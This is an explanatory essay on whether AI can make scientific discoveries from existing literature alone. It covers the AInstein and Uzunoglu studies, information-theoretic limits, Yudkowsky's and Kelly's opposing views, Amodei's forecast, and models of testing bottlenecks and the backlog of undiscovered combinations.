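*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tested a more directed version of the same process, in which one model proposes a solution and critics send it back for revision. A language model rewrote the abstracts of 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference as problems, leaving out the solutions. The models had to solve each problem without searching the literature or running code.

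Another language model, acting as judge, rated the best system's solutions feasible and complete for more than 70% of the problems. The system's solutions matched the published approach at most 19% of the time, so it was usually not just repeating the paper. In a blind comparison using newer papers, 20 AI researchers thought the model's solution addressed the problem better than the published one in 73.5% of the cases where they had a preference. They saw no significant difference in feasibility.

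These figures overstate how well the models did. The published solutions came from finished research, but nobody built or tested the proposed ones, and an untested plan can appear to solve every part of a problem. The researchers' agreement with one another was also only modestly above chance, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The models did worst when a solution had to come from another field. One paper sped up AI agents by borrowing a trick from computer processors, which start on a likely next step before they know whether they will need it. The models suggested more ordinary improvements, such as saving earlier results for reuse. Mishra and colleagues took this as a general limit on what models can do from memory. But they tested models much weaker than the one that disproved the unit distance conjecture by applying number theory to a geometry problem,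 so the limit has at least moved.

The study also provides some evidence about critics, from a separate set of 2,645 research-planning problems for which experts had written marking criteria. Revision improved scores by only about 2 to 4% when the critic wrote its own criteria, but by 23 to 26% when it had the experts' criteria. Some of that gain must have come from the solver, which also saw the criteria. But on the machine-learning problems, the critic's own list covered only about 70% of the experts' criteria, and most of what it missed was specific to the problem. A critic that relies on general criteria may therefore miss a detail that makes an idea fail.

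### Facts that appear only once

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) took a statistical approach and found that how much probability a model can give to true statements it has never seen depends on how many facts appear exactly once in its training data.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 documents with one fact in each, and 200 of the facts appear only once. If we remove a document at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact appears nowhere else. The chance that the next document will contain a new fact should therefore also be about 20%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

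A well-calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much probability as they really have, here 20%. In 2024, Kalai and Vempala used this to explain why models make things up. They assumed that the training data offer no way to tell unseen truths from falsehoods and that the falsehoods far outnumber the unseen truths. Under those assumptions, nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

Uzunoglu and colleagues added a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. Each has a probability of being true between α and β. They proved an upper limit on the probability that the model gives to the true ones:

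E[f(T ∩ C)] ≤ β (μ̂ + CE + √(3 ln(3/δ) ÷ N))

T is the set of true statements, C is the frontier, and f is the probability the model gives to a set of statements. E is the average over what might be true, given the training data. On the right, μ̂ is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by N, the number of documents, and CE measures how badly calibrated the model is. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It means that a model can't give unseen truths much more probability than the rate of once-seen facts multiplied by the best odds on the frontier.

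If β is 0.5, μ̂ is 0.2, CE is 0.05, N is a million and δ is 0.05, the square root is about 0.0035 and the upper limit is about 12.7%. The lower limit shrinks as more of the model's guesses fall outside the frontier. If α is also 0.5 and 60% of the guesses fall outside, the lower limit is about 2.9%, ignoring one term that is normally tiny.

The theory also implies a tradeoff between discoveries and false statements. On the frontier, the ratio of discoveries to false statements lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α and β are both one half, a model makes one false statement there for every discovery. If each frontier statement has only a 10% chance of being true, it makes nine. False statements from outside the frontier add to these. If they make up 60% of a model's guesses, it would make four false statements per discovery even with α and β at one half.

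The proof assumes that each document contains one statement, that the training data contain nothing false, and that the model never mixes frontier statements with ones it has seen when it assigns probabilities. Scientific papers break the first two assumptions, since many contain several claims and some claims are wrong. Nobody has a good way to measure α and β, so the formula can't yet predict how many discoveries a particular model will make.

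### Testing the theory on materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the main prediction by varying the share of once-seen facts from 0 to 100% while keeping the amount of training data fixed. In the materials test, they trained two open models on compounds recorded by November 2024 and asked them for the formulas of compounds first recorded by September 2025. An example counted as once-seen if no other training example had the same set of chemical elements.

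With no once-seen examples, the models found the right formula within 16 attempts for 21.3% of the new compounds. With 50% once-seen examples they found it for 22.5%, and with 100% for 27.8%. The gain of 6.5 percentage points from 0% to 100% is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

In the gene-regulation test, the models had to find a single change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity in three types of human cell. A sequence counted as once-seen if it shared no more than 150 letters with any other in the training data. Success again rose with the share of once-seen sequences.

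More varied training data does not fully explain why once-seen examples help. When the researchers kept 10,000 examples spread over exactly 5,000 sets of elements and changed only how evenly they were spread, success still rose with more once-seen examples. The effect disappeared when they trained on the same data three or five times, which made the models less well calibrated, as the theory predicts.

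Both tasks came with large hints. In the materials test, the prompt named the elements, which a chemist looking for a new material has to choose first. It also gave the desired properties and described the crystal's structure without identifying the atoms. Removing only the structural description lowered the best result from 27.8% to 20.6%.

The once-seen examples also explain only a small part of the success. The models found more than a fifth of the new compounds without any such examples, probably because their earlier training included a great deal of chemistry. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the new compounds, because they differed from the training data. On held-out compounds from the original database, discoveries and false answers rose together, as the theory predicts. On the newer compounds, almost every answer was already something the models had not seen, and more once-seen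 examples turned some of the false answers into correct ones.

However, the limit applies to a single attempt, not to the total number of discoveries. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of stating a particular unseen truth, it has about a 63% chance of stating it at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. How useful that is depends on how much work it takes to check 1,000 answers.

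## How much a capable AI could add without new data

If engineers fixed every weakness in how language models combine the facts they have learned, an AI could read everything ever published and work out what followed from it for as long as its computing budget allowed. People disagree widely about how much science this would produce before new experiments were needed.

### Relativity from a falling apple

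Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) gives the boldest answer, mostly through a story. In a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. After a month and a half, the 4,194,304 bits received form a single picture of another universe. The next picture starts to arrive ten years later. From three pictures, people work out much of that universe's physics.

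Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, although it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

Each picture in the story has over four million bits, far more than the twenty needed to single out one theory in a million. But Yudkowsky accepts that a bit helps answer a question only if it is related to that question and doesn't repeat information already received.

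A story isn't evidence, since its writer decides what the characters discover. Even in this story, the characters relied partly on new data. The second picture ruled out one of the two leading theories, and the third forced a major change to the other. In 2009, readers of Yudkowsky's essays discussed a real program that had found physical laws in data. One reader objected, in *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, that the program's makers had told it to look for conserved quantities, knowing this would help in that case. Yudkowsky agreed that the program did not support the claim about superintelligence and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

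The computational physicist titotal (2023) took the claim about the apple literally in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal accepts that a few frames would reveal a lot, perhaps including solid objects, three dimensions and constant acceleration. After that, each extra frame adds less. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure this kind of attraction in the 18th century, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind.

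Webcam footage of falling apples shows only that they fall at the same rate, and many theories explain that. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Physicists came to prefer relativity because of tiny effects that no webcam would record, such as a shift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

Some commenters replied that relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory for somebody with the right mathematics. Relativity also predicts Newton's formula for weak gravity, so an observation that fits the formula favours neither theory. titotal answered that Newton's theory takes far fewer symbols to write. The spaceship example helps the other side a little, because Einstein started from much the same thought on his way to relativity.

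Yudkowsky may therefore be right that a superintelligence would write down relativity, but it would still be far from knowing that the theory is true. If a million theories fit the data equally well, choosing between them takes about 20 more bits of relevant evidence, which more thinking won't supply.

An AI that reads scientific papers is in a much better position than one watching an apple fall, as titotal acknowledges. It has the results of centuries of experiments, many designed to distinguish between competing explanations. Whether it can solve an open problem without new data depends on whether those results already distinguish between the remaining answers.

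### What computation can't add

Information theory makes this limit exact. Let W be the thing somebody wants to know, X the available data, and Y anything that a person or a computer works out from the data. Mutual information, written I, is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The data-processing inequality states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

In words, no calculation on the data can reveal more about the world than the data already did.

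Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, and a test on cells gives the right answer 80% of the time. No analysis of that one result can be right more than 80% of the time. If three laboratories run independent tests of the same quality, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, because there are now three results to analyse instead of one.

For the inequality to apply, X has to include everything the reader brings to the problem, so for a language model it includes the training data. The inequality compares Y with what an ideal reader could get from X given unlimited time, which may be far more than anyone has got from X so far.

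Mathematics is the extreme case, because a theorem follows from its axioms and so a proof adds no information by this measure. Yet nobody knew that Erdős's unit distance conjecture was false until a model disproved it. This limit on information therefore doesn't measure how much is left to discover by thinking.

### Conclusions that are costly to reach

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure of information that takes the reader's abilities into account. Its example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the standard theory, the messages are as informative as the plain text because anybody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who can't break the code.

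Xu and colleagues start with the set of prediction methods that a reader is able to use, which they call V. They find the method in V that predicts Y best without seeing X, and the one that predicts it best with X. The usable information is the difference in the remaining uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose the opponent will attack at either dawn or dusk, with equal probability. Without the message, the reader has 1 bit of uncertainty. The encrypted message doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so its usable information is zero. Decrypting it reduces the uncertainty to zero, so the usable information becomes 1 bit. The standard measure gives 1 bit both before and after decryption.

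Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, says instead that processing can "only make existing information more usable". The two descriptions are compatible, and together they cover most of what recombination does. The papers on fish oil and the papers on Raynaud's syndrome already supported Swanson's hypothesis, but a doctor who had read only one of the two groups couldn't use that evidence.

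Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, went further and separated what a limited learner can learn from what merely looks random to it. Imagine sending somebody a dataset as a computer program plus whatever extra bits the program needs to reproduce the data exactly. Only programs that finish within a time limit T are allowed, and you pick the one that makes the total shortest:

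total length = |P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program and P(X) is the probability the program gives to the data. The length of the best program is the "epiplexity", or learnable structure. The extra bits are the part that looks random. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little learnable structure and little randomness. A million coin flips need a very short program and a million extra bits.

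Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the new value for each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so 8 bits specify it completely. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

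The programs that generated the three datasets were almost identical. With rule 15, the models soon learned everything there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because the results were effectively random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving for as long as training went on, so that simple rule had produced a lot of structure.

Game-playing systems show the same thing on a larger scale. AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, which worked because the rules settle who won. This is encouraging for mathematics, where the rules are also complete. It is less so for medicine, because nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body, so an AI can't practise on imaginary patients and trust the results. Epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, and Finzi and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee that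 the structure will help with any particular task.

Another of their experiments shows how quickly the computation needed to work something out can grow. They hid some of the starting cells and had a model predict the row after four steps of rule 30. The computation required rose exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model tried every possible set of values for them.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, applies this point to superintelligence. It distinguishes what the data imply from the much smaller part that anyone could work out in practice. A map already determines the shortest round trip through a list of cities, but 20 cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips, and a computer checking a billion per second would need almost two years to try them all. According to the essay, doing the same for a couple of hundred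 cities would take longer than the universe will last.

Checking every trip is infeasible, but mathematicians have found the provably shortest route through tens of thousands of cities by ruling out huge groups of routes at once. The example therefore partly supports the other side, because a better method can make a hopeless calculation routine. Nobody knows how many other hard problems have such a method.

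Even for a capable AI, some facts that follow from known laws are probably easier to find by experiment than by calculation. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal, for example, but storing an exact solution for 28 electrons on a grid with only ten points in each direction would take 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, and when these aren't accurate enough, it can be quicker to make the crystal and measure it.

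### Thinking and experiments

In his essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argues that nobody could learn how the body works just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a superintelligence couldn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly writes that even if physicists were 1,000 times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

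Kelly is right that experiments take time but underrates what old data may contain. Kelly criticized a scenario in which an AI solves the protein-folding problem in a few hours and then orders proteins by mail. Google DeepMind has since trained AlphaFold to predict the shapes of many proteins, using sequences and structures that biologists had collected over decades.

AlphaFold also shows the limits of existing data. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, points out that predictions are still poor for the flexible loops of antibodies, because the training data contain too few examples of them. When researchers used a later version of AlphaFold to screen newly designed proteins, many that it rated highly failed in the laboratory.

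Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrowed the economists' idea of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and similarly, extra intelligence may add little when something else is scarce. Amodei lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, lack of data, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them.

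Amodei nevertheless predicted that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. The AI he describes would direct laboratories and invent new instruments, so his forecast conflicts less with Kelly's argument than it seems to. We can infer little from it about what an AI could do with existing data alone.

Part of Amodei's argument does concern recombination. He believes that scientists who are better at connecting what biologists already know could make hundreds of major discoveries, and gives the gene-editing tool CRISPR as an example. Biologists had known about the natural system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to repurpose it. However, they learned what CRISPR does for bacteria only in 2007, and they needed that knowledge to repurpose it. They then took about five more years, part of which they spent on further experiments.

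Some critics find Amodei's forecast too optimistic, and others find it too cautious. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) expects slower progress because it sees human imperfections and legal constraints as more binding than Amodei does. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around the bottlenecks. Amodei partly agrees, since the essay expects intelligence to find ways around many of them in the long run. But in a later interview, quoted in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, Amodei still said that in biology "at some level, you just have to try things".

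### More combinations than tests

Weitzman's model of economic growth explains why the work of trying ideas would still limit progress even if coming up with them took no effort. A thousand facts make 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs, and one more fact adds 1,000 pairs, one with each existing fact. The same thousand facts make about 166 million groups of three, and one more fact adds 499,500.

Suppose a field has 1,000 known facts, which form 499,500 untested pairs. A laboratory can test 1,000 pairs a year, and one test in 1,000 leads to a new fact. In the first year, the tests remove 1,000 pairs from the list, but the one discovery adds 1,000 by pairing with each known fact, so 499,500 remain. The next discovery adds 1,001, and from then on the list grows. Doubling the number of tests would not shorten the list, because it would also double the discoveries, which add at least as many pairs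 as the tests remove.

The laboratory will therefore never run out of pairs to test, so a machine that proposed more of them would not help. The laboratory's progress depends on how many tests it can run and how often they succeed. In this sense, Weitzman placed the ultimate limit in the ability to turn potential ideas into usable form.

AI could raise the hit rate. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, modelled research as a series of costly tests, with a predictive model choosing which candidate to test next. In this setup, better predictions make success more likely, shorten the search and raise expected profits. They also warn that researchers may not see these gains without a large investment in testing capacity.

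*Superhuman Science* (2022), an earlier paper by the same economists, concluded that better predictions can raise or lower the demand for tests. To see how they can raise it, suppose exactly one of 100 compounds works, and finding it is worth $20 million. If a test costs $500,000, searching in random order takes about 50 tests and costs about $25 million on average, so no company would start. If an AI can pick out a compound with a 20% chance of working, the first test has an expected value of $4 million, so a company would pay for it.

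If a test costs only $100,000, the random search costs about $5 million, and the company would have run it even without AI. An AI that finds the compound in ten tests instead of 50 then reduces the demand for tests. AI predictions should therefore lead to the most new testing in fields where researchers had thought a search too expensive to attempt.

### How much faster research could go

If proposing ideas takes a share s of the time in a research project, and an AI makes it instant, the remaining work still takes 1 − s of the original time. The most that progress can speed up is therefore

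1 ÷ (1 − s)

A ten-year project with three years of thinking and seven of testing would still take seven years if the thinking took no time. Computer engineers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. The shares in the table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Share of time spent proposing | Greatest speed-up if proposing is instant | If testing also takes half as long |
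|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 40 times |

Real projects can fall outside this range. The search that led to baricitinib took two days, under 1% of the time it took to get the drug authorised for COVID-19, so making the search instant would have sped up the whole project by a factor of about 1.007. By contrast, nearly all the work on the unit distance problem was thinking.

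If testing stayed as slow as it is now, Amodei's tenfold speed-up would require biologists to be spending 90% of their time thinking. That seems unlikely, because experiments on animals take months and those on people take years. The forecast therefore depends on running more experiments at once, needing fewer of them, or inventing quicker ones.

The formula assumes that a project needs the same number of tests however good its ideas are, and a capable AI would break this assumption first. If one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. A cleverer chemist could find it with ten tests by numbering the compounds in binary, from 0000000000 to 1111111111, and preparing one mixture for each digit. Each mixture contains the compounds that have a 1 in that digit. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's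 number are 1, and the rest are 0.

Ten tests, all run on the same day, have replaced 512 in the search for one active compound among 1,024. The method works only if a single compound is active and the others don't interfere with it. Fewer than ten yes-or-no tests wouldn't be enough, because each result provides at most 1 bit and singling out one compound in 1,024 takes 10 bits.

Better candidates can also make each test smaller. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the size of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many.

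### Evidence from real searches

In practice, better choices have produced smaller gains than the ten mixtures would suggest. In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) combined a language model that proposes candidates with a statistical model that predicts how well each will do and how uncertain the prediction is. The system uses both numbers to choose the next test, then updates its predictions with the result. After 200 evaluations in an antibody-design task, its best candidates had an average binding energy 18.2% lower (which is better) than those from a language model that only reflected on its own proposals.

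On the antibody task, the system did only about as well as AntBO, a specialised program from 2022. Much of its advantage over the language model may therefore come from established methods for choosing experiments. The test also scored antibodies by computer, and real ones might behave differently.

Ding describes a model trained on old records of chemical reactions, including failures, that recommended conditions for making new materials. In the laboratory, its recommendations worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that people chose. The failure rate halved, but the number of attempts needed for each success fell only from about 1.28 to 1.12, because people were already quite good at choosing conditions.

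Failed reactions rarely appear in papers, so this model had facts that reading papers would not have provided. Laboratories also have unused information in data they have kept but not fully examined. Ding cites a project that searched about 22,000 old mass-spectrometry records for reactions nobody had noticed, then confirmed some of them with further experiments. If laboratories opened their archives, an AI could do much more of this searching without new measurements.

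Scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses to Codreanu and colleagues in September 2026, as Weitzman's model would predict. In the scientists' own judgement, ideas are arriving faster than they can test them, but this doesn't show that the ideas are good. A scientist who receives ten times as many mediocre suggestions will also have a longer list, with no reason to work through it. It would be more useful to ask scientists what share of the hypotheses they tested turned out to be right, before and after they began using AI.

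The pattern across fields is clearer evidence. Yu and colleagues note that language models have advanced most in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check answers with little effort and as often as necessary. According to a reader's comment on *it's in the literature*, Tudor Achim, who heads the AI mathematics company Harmonic, treats a model's false statements as a source of creativity. The model tries a wide range of approaches, most of them wrong, and a proof checker rejects the failures. Hospitals can't use this kind of trial and error on patients. The newsletter's writer doubts that filling gaps between literatures will work nearly as well in other sciences as in mathematics.

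Fields also differ in the material they offer, and in a March 2026 paper, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect the returns to AI to vary accordingly. They contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where unexplained results are scarce. A physicist may check an idea against existing measurements in an afternoon and still make no progress, because those measurements already agree with the accepted theory.

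### Stock and flow

Decades of publishing have built up a backlog of useful combinations that nobody has noticed, and an AI could work through this backlog once. Further combinations become possible only when somebody publishes a new fact, so their supply depends on continued research.

A field with 1,000 facts has 499,500 pairs of facts. If it adds 50 facts in a year, it gains 51,225 pairs, counting those among the new facts, so the old pairs equal about ten years of new ones. But people have already looked through the old pairs. Suppose one old pair in 10,000 still contains a useful discovery, compared with one new pair in 2,000. The old pairs then contain about 50 discoveries and the new pairs add about 26 a year, so the old pairs hold only about two years' worth of discoveries.

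These rates are guesses, but they show how a backlog could mislead forecasters. If an AI cleared the backlog in two years while keeping up with the flow, the field would make about 51 discoveries a year and then drop back to 26. Anyone who extrapolated from those two years would expect about twice as many discoveries as the field could sustain.

Mathematics may be going through such a burst. The 32 famous problems resolved in six months came from a list of 100, and at that rate the other 68 would be resolved in about 13 months. Mathematicians will pose new problems, but those won't have decades of unsuccessful work behind them. But mathematics doesn't need experiments to produce new facts to combine, since every theorem can be used to prove others, whereas most new facts in biology have to come from a laboratory.

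The stock of discoveries available from existing papers can also grow, because a stronger model can find links that a weaker one missed. Each generation of models may therefore start another burst of discoveries. Earlier models will have found the easiest links, but cheaper computing may make the harder ones worth pursuing.

Waiting times can show whether an AI's discoveries come from the stock or the flow. The unit distance proof came from the stock because it had been possible for more than half a century, while the baricitinib proposal came from the flow because the last facts behind it were less than two weeks old. If researchers recorded the waiting time of every AI discovery in a field, a falling average would suggest that the stock was running down and that further progress would depend more on how quickly people produced new facts.
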